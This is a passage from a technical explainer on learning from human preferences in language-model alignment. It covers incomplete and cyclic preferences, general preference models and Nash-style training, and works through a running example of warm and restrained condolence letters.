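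Even with unlimited data, the developer can't estimate $\gamma$ from the labels and has to assume a value, because doubling $\gamma$ while halving the distance between each letter's warmth and restraint scores gives exactly the same label probabilities. If $\gamma$ is really 0.14 and the developer sets it to 0.28, the best fit scores A at (2.5, 1.5) instead of (3, 1). The total is right, but the letters look less different than they are. The developer also can't tell from the labels which of two dimensions is warmth. With three or more dimensions, infinitely many sets of utilities fit equally well, and none of the individual dimensions can be recovered.

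This affects which policies a developer can find. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it in expected utility. The developer can always find the policy that is best under equal weights, because the labels determine the total utility. With two dimensions, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned utilities is also best for some weighting of the true ones. But if $\gamma$ was set too high, the developer can't find some of the Pareto optimal policies. In the example, putting all the weight on the learned warmth score is equivalent to weighting true warmth at 0.75, so the developer can't find the best policy for someone who cares only about warmth. With three dimensions, policies for very unequal weights may be only approximately Pareto optimal, and with more than three the guarantee covers only weights close to equal.

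All of this assumes that experts answer "incomparable" because their objectives conflict, not because they lack information. Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, which supports the assumption. But they also cite one in which people did so when the options were similarly attractive. If a labeller answered "incomparable" because they hadn't understood a letter, the model would treat the label as evidence of a conflict between warmth and restraint.

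### Where completeness returns

A standard training algorithm needs a single number, so the two dimensions are usually combined with fixed weights. As with rubric scores, this makes the preferences complete again. The table shows the weighted scores and the best policy when the reference policy is uniform and $\beta$, now the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1.

| Weight on warmth | Scores of A+, B and A | Policy writes A+ | B | A |
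|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 12% | 87% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.2, 2.0, 2.0 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 | 88% | 0.2% | 12% |

Each weight gives a complete ranking, and a modest change in the weight reverses the policy. Even equal weights aren't neutral, because they tie A and B exactly, and repairing one phrase then decides which letter ranks higher. Other formulas that return one number have the same effect. For instance, scoring each letter by the worse of its two dimensions also ties A with B and puts A+ ahead.

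There also isn't always a correct weight to learn. Wang imagines ethicists who agree on every value and are certain of them all, but who also agree that no precise exchange rate between the values is the right one. Wang notes that engineers working on self-driving cars set the weights for safety, comfort and progress by running test scenarios, and that nobody presents the result as an ethical judgment.

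Language-model developers often have separate scores but add them up before optimisation. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains five small scoring heads on one frozen language model, for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context, and uses their unweighted average as the reward. The paper mentions an earlier model, ArmoRM, that predicts 19 attributes and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. This is more flexible, but the weighted sum still ranks every pair of answers to the same prompt. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compares three reward-model designs, one of which feeds the outputs of a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head into a third head that learns to predict a single weighted score.

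The pattern is similar when the rewards come from different sources. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes multi-objective methods in general as taking a calibrated weighted sum of the rewards. Its examples include Kimi k1.5, whose developers combined automatic checks, a learned reward model and a reward for length. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) assumes the weights are known from the start.

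An exception is *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), which gives the policy itself a separate output head for each objective and trains the heads with DPO. When using the model, someone can select one head, such as the warm or restrained one for the letters, or blend several. Each head still has its own complete implicit reward, but nobody has to set the balance between warmth and restraint until a user requests a letter.

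### Choosing without a fixed weighting

Amartya Sen argued in 1997 that someone with incomplete preferences can rationally choose any option that no other option dominates. Drago and colleagues connect this view to Pareto optimality. A developer could apply it by sampling several letters, scoring each in both dimensions and discarding the dominated ones, which would remove A and keep A+ and B.

This filter removes fewer letters as dimensions are added. If the scores in different dimensions were independent, about 4 of 20 sampled letters would be undominated with two dimensions, and about 14 with five. In practice good letters tend to be good in several ways, so the filter would remove more letters than these figures suggest. But it would still keep a letter that was slightly warmer than all the others and terrible in every other respect. Replacing dominance with agreement among a range of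 weights, as in Wang's proposal, would remove such letters, but someone would have to choose the range.

The same idea could supply a training reward. A letter would earn 1 if no other letter in the sample dominates it, and 0 otherwise. If the sample contains all three letters, A+ and B earn 1 and A earns 0. Small errors in the scores would not upset an even split between A+ and B, because B loses its reward only if the scoring model's estimate of the difference in restraint is off by at least 1.8. But an error of just over 0.2 in one dimension is enough to hide the preference for A+ over A. The reward also favours B over A whenever A+ is in the sample, although nobody prefers B to A. This does little harm as long as the policy can write A+ instead.

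The system still has to select one of the remaining letters. A fixed rule, such as sending the shortest, is predictable and takes little compute, but users would always get the same kind of letter. Choosing at random avoids that, and Wang adds that it is fast and may be fairer. It suits a choice between holiday destinations better than a choice like the one Sartre's student faced, between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang also argues that choosing at random partly breaks the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which would matter if people ever wanted to hold AI agents accountable for their choices.

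Randomising can also rule out compromises. Suppose letter C scores 1.9 for both warmth and restraint. None of the other letters dominates it, and a user might well like it best. But a policy that chooses between A+ and B by coin toss averages 2.1 in each dimension, so it dominates one that always writes C. For the same reason, no weighting of warmth and restraint puts C first. Any method that judges policies by their average scores will therefore reject C, even though each colleague receives one letter, not an average. The stricter test from 2025 would keep C, because some utilities that fit the partial order put it above both A+ and B.

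Deferring to a person takes time and attention, especially if there are 14 letters to read. People can reduce the burden by deciding once for many cases. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in the United States, in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and plotted their effects on deaths, regional inequality and transport distance. They removed the dominated rules and left the choice among the others to policymakers. Each rule ranks all the patients whenever a liver becomes available, so once policymakers adopt one, the system that applies it has a complete ranking again.

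Wang also considers whether an agent could close a preference gap by revising its own objectives, as people sometimes do when they deliberate. Wang knows of no technology that does this the way people do. Such revision would also make the agent's goals harder to track and could let them drift from what its users want. Perhaps people should also make some trade-offs themselves.

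## General preference models

No set of scores reproduces the labels for the three condolence letters, where people choose A+ over A 90 per cent of the time and split evenly between B and each of the others. A general preference model does without scores. It takes a prompt $x$ and two outputs together and predicts how often people prefer the first. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, place one condition on the models they learn:

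$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1.$$

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which this probability is $\sigma$ of the difference between two scores.

Researchers mostly adopt general preference models because scores can't represent a preference cycle. Without scores, preferences no longer have to be transitive, but a form of completeness remains. Suppose we count $y$ as at least as preferred as $y'$ whenever the model gives $y$ at least a one-half probability of being preferred to $y'$. The probabilities for the two responses sum to one, so they can't both be below one half. This rule therefore ranks every pair, including pairs that nobody compared, and a probability of exactly one half counts as a tie.

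In the letters example, the reader's preferences are transitive but incomplete. A model that reproduces the reader's choices perfectly has preferences that are complete but intransitive, because A ties with B and B ties with A+, yet A loses to A+. Someone who inspected only the model might conclude that the reader was inconsistent, when in fact the reader had no ranking of A against B or of B against A+.

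### Outputs as points in a plane

The most direct way to build a general preference model is to put both outputs into one prompt and train a language model to pick the better one. Each pair needs a separate run, so comparing every pair among 20 outputs takes 190 runs, or 380 if each pair appears in both orders. The model's choice can also depend on which output comes first. Shuffling the order during training reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, so the probability that A beats B in one order and the probability that B beats A in the other may not sum to one.

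Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems. Their model reads each output once and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers, with an even number of entries. Each successive pair of entries is a point in a plane. If $y$ is at $(a, b)$ and $y'$ is at $(a', b')$ in some plane, that plane contributes

$$s(y \succ y') = ab' - ba'.$$

The model adds up the contributions, weighting each plane according to the prompt, and applies $\sigma$ to the total. Swapping the outputs reverses the sign of $s$, so the probabilities always sum to one. Mathematicians call a form with this property skew-symmetric. Twenty letters now take 20 runs, and comparing them afterwards takes almost no compute. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Peter Fishburn, who used skew-symmetric forms in the early 1980s to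 build a utility theory without transitivity.

If every output has the same second coordinate $c$, the formula becomes $c(a - a')$, which is the Bradley-Terry model again. Letting the second coordinate vary makes cycles possible. In polar form, with $L$ and $L'$ for the distances from the origin,

$$s(y \succ y') = L L' \sin\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the anticlockwise angle from $y$ to $y'$. An output therefore beats anything less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and three outputs spaced 120 degrees apart each beat the next, all the way round.

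Suppose three labellers rank the warm letter A, the restrained letter B and a practical letter that offers help with the funeral. One ranks them warm, restrained, practical, another restrained, practical, warm, and the third practical, warm, restrained. By two votes to one, the group prefers warm to restrained, restrained to practical and practical to warm. These majorities form a cycle even though each labeller's preferences are complete and transitive. Three points 120 degrees apart, each about 0.89 from the origin, reproduce the two-to-one proportions, because $0.89^2 \times \sin 120^\circ \approx \log 2$, the log-odds of a two-to-one vote.

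Zhang and colleagues proved that with enough planes the model can store any pattern of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. For $n$ outputs, $n$ planes are enough. In plane $k$, set output $i$'s first coordinate to half its log-odds of beating output $k$, and its second coordinate to 1 if $k = i$ and 0 otherwise. The score of $i$ against $j$ is then half of $i$'s log-odds of beating $j$ minus half of $j$'s log-odds of beating $i$. These log-odds are negatives of each other, so the score equals $i$'s full log-odds of beating $j$. But a model that can store any pattern can fit the observed comparisons and still predict anything about a pair that nobody compared. In practice Zhang and colleagues used between one and four planes and computed the vectors from the text, so predictions about new pairs depend on what the network has learned.

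### Storing the letters exactly

Two planes are enough for the three letters and two more: B+, which is the restrained letter with a better opening line, and a warm letter so much better than A+ that people choose it over B.

| Letter | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| A+ | (2.2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| B | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B+ | (0, 0) | (1, −2.2) |
| Much better warm letter | (4.4, 1) | (0, −2.2) |

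The score of A+ against A is $2.2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0 = 2.2$, which gives 90 per cent. Both score 0 against B, because B's entries are zero in every plane where A or A+ has a nonzero entry. B+ beats B 90 per cent of the time but splits evenly with A and A+, a pattern that no single threshold on a score could reproduce. The much better warm letter beats B 90 per cent of the time, so the model can represent small improvements that don't break a tie as well as a large one that does.

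(Zhang and colleagues give every vector a length of 1. For the original three letters, A+ and A can then lie at right angles in the first plane, with a weight of 2.2 on that plane, and B can lie in the second.)

The stored probability of one half for A over B still doesn't show whether the labellers had a preference gap, were indifferent or disagreed. But the small-improvement test can rule out general indifference, because the model also keeps the even split between A+ and B, which the Bradley-Terry fit changed to 64 per cent.

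A developer could let the two preference probabilities sum to less than one, with the remainder being the chance that a labeller abstains. The model could then give A and B a 1 per cent chance each of being preferred, instead of having to treat the pair as a tie. The skew-symmetric construction doesn't allow this by itself, because $\sigma(s)$ and $\sigma(-s)$ always sum to one.

Chawla and colleagues faced a similar problem when they measured language models' own preferences, because the models often refused to choose, or stated that they were picking at random. Each ranking in their mixture therefore includes a random-choice term:

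$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

The choice is a fair coin toss with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows the scores $\theta$. Since $\alpha$ is the same for every pair in a ranking, it can't represent A and B as hard to compare without doing the same for A+ and A.

### A gap that looks like a cycle

A single plane can't represent a cycle together with an output that beats every member of it. To beat them all, the output would need their vectors to lie within one half-turn, but the vectors in a cycle go all the way round. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. They also showed that adding planes helps only partly, because for any fixed number of planes, some arrangement of a cycle still rules out such an output. They add an ordinary Bradley-Terry score to the vectors, so that an output can beat the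 whole cycle if its score is high enough.

Huang and colleagues justify their approach with a theorem that splits any table of pairwise log-odds into a ranking and a remainder. An output's score in the ranking is its average log-odds against all outputs, including itself. Subtracting the differences between these scores from the table leaves the remainder, which they call the cyclic component. In it, each output's log-odds average zero.

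For the letters, the averages are 0.73 for A+, 0 for B and −0.73 for A, so the ranking puts B in the middle, as the Bradley-Terry fit did. The remainder is a cycle in which A+ beats A, A beats B, and B beats A+, each by 0.73. But none of the labellers had cyclic preferences. The cycle is only the correction needed to cancel the preferences involving B that the ranking wrongly implies and to restore the full preference for A+ over A. A large cyclic component is therefore poor evidence of cyclic preferences, and a developer who discarded it as noise would be left with a complete ranking that nobody held.

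### How well the models predict

To test their model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each answer is rated on four qualities, including honesty and helpfulness. They built cycles by switching the quality that decided each comparison. Their model predicted every choice in all four sets of cycles, while a Bradley-Terry model scored between 50.0 and 62.9 per cent. They describe those scores as little better than guessing, but no ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the most a Bradley-Terry model could score was 67 per cent. They also tested on the same dataset they used for training, although with different comparison pairs. The results confirm that their model can learn cycles, but these cycles came from a rule the researchers chose.

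The advantage on ordinary preference data is smaller and depends on the baseline. The table gives the average RewardBench accuracy of each Bradley-Terry model and its best general preference counterpart, first as Zhang and colleagues reported it and then as Huang and colleagues reported it after retraining both kinds of model.

| Language model and study | Bradley-Terry | General preference |
|---|---|---|
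| Gemma 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| Gemma 2B, Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues | 90.5% | 91.1% |

Most of the original 7-point gain for the smaller model disappeared because the Bradley-Terry baseline improved. On RewardBench 2, a harder test in which models pick the best of four answers, the two retrained 8-billion-parameter models both scored 70.1 per cent, and Huang and colleagues' hybrid scored 71.0 per cent. On the questions with several equally valid answers, the hybrid scored 74.5 per cent and the other two each scored 73.5 per cent.

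Ye and colleagues had earlier found larger gains on reasoning questions with a model that reads both outputs together. Its accuracy on these questions was 94.8 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for a Bradley-Terry model trained from the same 8-billion-parameter network on the same data. The two models were close on the other categories. Reading two solutions side by side may make it easier to spot an error, so the gain may have nothing to do with intransitive preferences.

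General preference models can also improve the trained policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline, Umer and colleagues reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning on a Bradley-Terry reward. Their method, which trains on each plane's signal separately, reached only 44.2 per cent with one plane, so most of the improvement came from using several. This can help even if nobody's preferences form a cycle, because several planes can keep different qualities separate.

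None of these tests checks whether the models predict one half for pairs that people can't rank. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives some idea of their precision. Five models of a simplified design, each trained separately starting from the same network, agreed with the reference labels on 74 to 75 per cent of unseen comparisons. Averaging their predictions raised this only to 75.7 per cent. A model with errors on this scale could easily give A+ a 60 per cent chance against B, which would break the exact pattern in the table of letters.

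### Evidence that preferences form cycles

Papers on general preference models often cite Amos Tversky's 1969 work on intransitive choices. Ye and colleagues suggest that the roughly 70 per cent accuracy of Bradley-Terry models in practice may be further evidence of such choices, but disagreement among labellers would also limit accuracy.

The argument that group preferences can contain cycles is mainly mathematical. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward can respect every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Three labellers are enough to create a cycle, as in the example with the practical letter. If rankings are drawn at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of outputs grows. Real labellers agree about many outputs, so cycles should be less common in their preferences.

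This criterion does not detect preference gaps. If more than half of people prefer $y$ to $y'$, the reward must score $y$ higher, but if neither response has a majority, any order is allowed. In the condolence letter example, any scores that put A+ above A satisfy the criterion, whatever score B gets.

The evidence about language models that judge outputs is more direct. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) extended AlpacaEval to look for cycles in a judge's choices between models' answers. If a judge's preferences are cyclic, comparing every model with the same baseline can give a misleading ranking, so the paper recommends tournaments. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 shows significant intransitivity and that six prompt templates helped little. It treats the cycles as a fault and removes them from the data used to train judges, whereas a general preference model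 would learn them.

Neither treatment is right if the cycles come from forced choices between outputs that the judge can't rank. Suppose one labeller compares each pair of the three letters once, prefers A+ to A and tosses a coin for the other two pairs. A quarter of the time, B will lose to A and beat A+, which completes a cycle. Deleting one of the labels would create a ranking that the labeller doesn't have, and storing all three would record two coin tosses as preferences.

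### A defence of scalar rewards

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defends ordinary reward models against the criticism that they mishandle majority preferences. This criticism is based on the Borda count, which can fail to rank first a Condorcet winner, an output that a majority prefers to each alternative. The paper argues that this failure seldom matters because developers usually pay for only one label per pair.

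If each pair has exactly one label, each choice frequency is 0 or 1, and an output's Borda count depends only on how many comparisons it won. An output that won all its comparisons has the most wins, so it gets the highest score. If all the labels fit one ranking, the numbers of wins run from $n-1$ down to 0, and the scores reproduce that ranking. In a cycle of three outputs, each has one win, so all three scores are equal.

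When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote before training and using only the winner. The scores then rank outputs by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule), so a Condorcet winner always comes first.

This is a reasonable reply to critics who worry about cycles, though with one label per pair the "majority" is a single person. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labels. Their framework also allows "incomplete" preferences, by which they mean only that some pairs have no label. They assume that every label expresses a strict preference and say that ties can be resolved arbitrarily.

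With the three letters, that assumption decides the result. If the one labeller for each pair prefers A+ to A and tosses a coin over B, these four outcomes are equally likely:

| Results of the coin tosses | Order of the fitted scores |
|---|---|
| A and A+ both beat B | A+, A, B |
| A+ beats B, B beats A | A+, B, A |
| B beats both | B, A+, A |
| A beats B, B beats A+ | All three equal |

In the first three cases, the theorem holds and the reward model perfectly recovers the ranking in the labels, but the labeller does not hold any of these rankings. In the last case, the model fails to recover the labeller's only preference.

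Majority voting does not help. If 101 people label each pair, and each tosses a coin when the pair includes B, one side must still win every vote, and even a 51 to 50 win counts as much as a 91 to 10 win for A+ over A. The same four outcomes are about equally likely. Training on all the individual labels would at least keep B close to the middle, with scores near the earlier +0.58, 0 and −0.58.

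## Nash-style preference learning

With no scores to maximise, a developer who uses a general preference model can train the policy to win comparisons instead. Two policies each write an output for the same prompt, and according to the preference model $\pi$ beats $\pi'$ with average probability

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_y \sum_{y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

This depends on the opponent, so it isn't obvious which policy is best. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which they first released in 2023, chose the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

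$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Every policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so its minimum win rate across all rivals can't be higher than one half. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some policy reaches one half. No rival beats that policy more than half the time. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium, and we can call the policy a Nash policy.

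Voting theorists had the same idea much earlier. Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 that an election could end in a lottery between candidates, chosen so that no other lottery would beat it on average in a vote. Peter Fishburn developed the theory of these maximal lotteries in the 1980s. Researchers later rediscovered the solution for dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins, and called it the von Neumann winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, among methods that use only anonymous pairwise choices, this solution has essentially the smallest worst-case loss of average benefit to the people choosing. The result assumes that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that person's own scores, and therefore that individuals have complete preferences.

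### The letters without a penalty

Suppose a policy writes A+, B and A with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Labellers choose A+ over A 90 per cent of the time and split evenly on the other pairs, so the three letters have these win rates against the policy:

$$\text{A+}:\; 0.5 + 0.4c, \qquad \text{B}:\; 0.5, \qquad \text{A}:\; 0.5 - 0.4a.$$

A rival that mixes letters can't win more often than the best letter in its mix, so the policy is a Nash policy exactly when none of these win rates exceeds one half. The win rate of A+ exceeds one half whenever $c$ is positive, and no letter's does when $c$ is zero. The Nash policies are therefore all the mixtures of A+ and B, including always writing B, and none of them ever writes A. These are the same policies that remained after discarding dominated letters.

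The match also holds for more than three letters if strict preferences form a partial order and people split evenly on every pair they can't rank. No output wins more than half the time against an undominated output, so no policy beats a mixture of undominated outputs. A policy that sometimes writes a dominated output loses to any mixture of undominated outputs that includes one dominating that output. The Nash policies are therefore exactly the mixtures of undominated outputs. If we add B+, the improved restrained letter, they become the mixtures of A+ and B+. They stay the same if we also add the two rambling letters that lifted B above A+ in the Bradley-Terry ranking.

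With a perfect preference model, Nash learning doesn't have to rank B against A+, but only if the splits are exactly even. If 51 per cent of labellers choose A+ over B, the win rate of A+ becomes $0.5 + 0.01b + 0.4c$. This exceeds one half unless the policy always writes A+, so always writing A+ is now the only Nash policy. The table shows the effect of a preference model that is wrong by one percentage point on both pairs that involve B.

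| Predicted: A+ over B | Predicted: B over A | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% or 51% | Always A+ |
| 49% | 51% | Always B |
| 49% | 49% | B 95.2%, A+ 2.4%, A 2.4% |

In the last row, the tiny errors create a cycle in which A+ beats A, A beats B, and B beats A+. The policy then writes A as often as A+, although nine in ten labellers prefer A+.

### Mixed policies from cycles

Cyclic preferences can make a policy divide its probability between outputs, just as a lack of preference between them can. In the earlier example of the warm, restrained and practical letters, two-thirds of labellers prefer warm to restrained, two-thirds prefer restrained to practical, and two-thirds prefer practical to warm. A policy that always writes one of these letters loses two times in three to a policy that always writes the letter that beats it. The Nash policy writes each letter a third of the time,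 even though a majority strictly prefers one letter in every pair. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a language model trained on cyclic preferences over three colours came to name each about 33 per cent of the time.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* works out when a Nash policy mixes outputs, assuming that no pair ties. If one output has a majority against every other, the only Nash policy always writes that output. Otherwise every Nash policy mixes at least three. It can't mix only two, because one of them would beat the other and therefore beat the mixture. A cycle among three outputs doesn't guarantee mixing. If a fourth output beat each of the three by 51 per cent to 49, the Nash policy would always write the fourth.

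The same paper argues that mixed policies should be the usual result. It assumes that each labeller ranks the outputs at random, with more popular outputs tending to come higher. As the number of outputs $n$ grows, the chance that one of them beats all the others goes to zero, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three labellers. The paper presents mixed policies as a way to preserve minority preferences without a penalty. But the theorem assumes a limit on how much more popular one output can be than another, however many outputs there are. This is implausible for a language model, because most of its possible outputs are gibberish.

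A Nash policy can also ignore a minority's preferences completely. In one of the paper's examples, three of five labellers rank the outputs $y_3, y_1, y_2$ and the other two rank them $y_1, y_2, y_3$. The Nash policy always outputs $y_3$, which two labellers rank last. A Bradley-Terry reward would be highest for $y_1$, which everyone ranks first or second.

The assumption that no two responses tie rules out the case of the condolence letters. The paper defends the assumption by arguing that a more precise comparison can always break a tie, but the reader may have no ranking of B against the other letters for such a comparison to reveal.

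Even people with preference gaps can produce cycles. Munos and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of people and three outputs. Each group strictly prefers one output in one pair and splits evenly on the other two pairs, much like the reader of the letters. The three strict preferences form a cycle, so the population as a whole prefers each output to the next by two to one. If one group shrinks to 30 per cent and the others grow to 35, the Nash policy moves only slightly, from equal thirds to 35, 35 and 30 per cent. A policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward without a penalty would always write the same output.

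### Adding the KL penalty

In practice developers charge both players for moving away from the reference policy, so the first player's payoff is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') \;-\; \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;+\; \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give a condition for it that is equivalent to

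$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the formula for the best policy in ordinary RLHF, except that an output's reward is now its win rate against the policy itself. For the letters, with a uniform reference policy, the win rates above give

$$\log\frac{a}{b} = \frac{0.4\,c}{\beta}, \qquad \log\frac{b}{c} = \frac{0.4\,a}{\beta}.$$

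At $\beta = 0.1$ these become $a = b\,e^{4c}$ and $c = b\,e^{-4a}$. Since the probabilities sum to one, we can solve for them numerically. The policy writes A+ about 52 per cent of the time, B 42 per cent and A 5 per cent. The table compares this with the results for other penalties, and for the case where 51 per cent of labellers choose A+ over B.

| Penalty | A+, B and A if labellers split evenly on A+ and B | A+, B and A if 51% choose A+ over B |
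|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 52%, 42%, 5% | 54%, 41%, 5% |
| β = 0.01 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 73%, 27%, 0% |
| β = 0.001 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 99.995%, 0.005%, 0% |
| None | Any mixture of A+ and B | 100%, 0%, 0% |

With an even split, weakening the penalty brings the probabilities of A+ and B together. With Bradley-Terry scores it drove them apart, and A+ already had 99.7 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$. The results differ because A+'s only advantage over B is that it beats A more often, which matters less as the policy writes A less. In effect, each letter's reward is its Borda count among the policy's own outputs, so it changes during training. A fixed reward keeps favouring A+ for beating A even after the policy has stopped writing A.

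(If the reference policy isn't uniform, a weak penalty leaves A+ and B at roughly their reference odds.)

Rewards and win rates are in different units, so the same penalty $\beta$ has a different effect in the two methods. Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds and have no upper limit, while win rates lie between 0 and 1. A 90 per cent preference corresponds to a score difference of 2.2, but to a win rate only 0.4 above one half. Munos and colleagues tried several values for each method and chose 0.05 for the reward and 0.008 for the win rates.

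The contrast in the letters isn't due to units, though. Ye and colleagues mention a version of the game whose payoff is the log-odds of winning. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, this game splits into two separate reward-maximisation problems, which is ordinary RLHF. The letters don't fit that model, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the log-odds game still divides the probability almost equally between A+ and B.

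The small-improvement test looks better here than it did for a fixed reward. Suppose a user shows the system two letters and asks it to pick one, and the reference policy is equally likely to pick either. If a share $p$ of labellers prefers the first, the equilibrium odds in its favour are

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{p - 0.5}{\beta}\right).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the system picks A+ over A 98 per cent of the time and splits evenly on the two pairs that involve B. A single preference model produces this pattern, whereas a reward model required scores that changed from one prompt to the next.

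Asking about pairs also distinguishes this case from a cycle. In the cycle, the system picks the warm letter over the restrained one 84 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, and almost always under a weaker penalty. The same is true of the other pairs in the cycle.

Errors in the preference model can still upset the even splits. If the model wrongly gives A+ a 60 per cent chance against B, the odds favour A+ by 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 270,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.008$, the value Munos and colleagues used.

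### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

Training for a Nash policy is harder than maximising a fixed reward because the opponent changes too. The obvious method is self-play, where the policy trains against its current self. However, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that with standard updates the policy tends to circle the equilibrium, and only the average of all its past versions converges. Storing and running every past version is impractical for a large language model.

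Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose latest policy converges. (MD stands for mirror descent, a general method of optimisation.) Each step, with step size $\eta$, works like this:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy to make an opponent, $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$.
2. Work out each output's win rate against that opponent, $P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)$.
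3. Start from the opponent's probabilities and raise those of outputs with high win rates, so that $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big)$.

For the letters, this example uses $\beta = 0.1$, a uniform reference policy and the theorem's step sizes, which shrink from 10. The first opponent is the reference policy. A+ beats it 63 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent and A 37 per cent, so the first step overshoots and gives A+ 75 per cent, B 20 per cent and A 5 per cent. Later opponents produce A less often, which reduces the lead of A+. After six steps the probabilities are 59, 36 and 4 per cent, and they are still converging to 52, 42 and 5 per cent.

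The theorem says that after $T$ steps

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{8}{\beta^2 (T+1)}.$$

This bound guarantees little when the penalty is weak. At $\beta = 0.008$, it falls below 1 only after about 125,000 steps. It also applies to a policy stored as a table with a separate probability for every output, not to a language model. For neural networks, Munos and colleagues use a simpler version. The current policy writes one output, the mixed opponent writes another, and the reward is the predicted probability that people prefer the first, minus the penalty. The weight of the reference policy in the opponent is set separately. A weight of 0 gives self-play, and a weight of 1 means training against the fixed reference policy.

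They tested this on text summarisation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 human comparisons, and it reached about 78 per cent accuracy, against 76 per cent for a reward model of the same size. They then trained each policy for 10,000 steps and used a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge the policies' summaries against each other.

| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
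|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a review from October 2026, still cites the figure of 59.8 per cent in comparing the two methods. Munos and colleagues said that the experiment was not meant to show that either method is superior, since the two relied on different learned models and nobody had tuned them thoroughly. The figure also comes from the best of several settings. The results for 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 vary erratically, by more than the sampling error of about 2 points, so some of the advantage may be luck in a single training run.

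The drawback of training against a fixed opponent is much clearer. The policy trained only against the reference policy beat it 94 per cent of the time, but lost to every other trained policy. Munos and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit how the preference model compares responses with those of that one opponent.

### Later algorithms and the evidence for them

Most later algorithms solve the same game in a different way. In Magnetic Preference Optimization, the developer periodically replaces the reference policy with the latest trained policy, so that successive policies approach an equilibrium of the unpenalised game. For the letters at $\beta = 0.1$, the first round ends at 52 per cent A+, 42 per cent B and 5 per cent A, the second at 55, 44 and 0.6 per cent, and later rounds settle near 56 per cent A+ and 44 per cent B. The equilibrium isn't unique when there are exact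 ties, although Wang and colleagues describe it as unique. The final split between A+ and B therefore depends on the starting policy and the penalty, as well as on how strongly labellers prefer A+ to A. Labellers split evenly between A+ and B in direct comparisons, so those comparisons don't explain the lead of A+.

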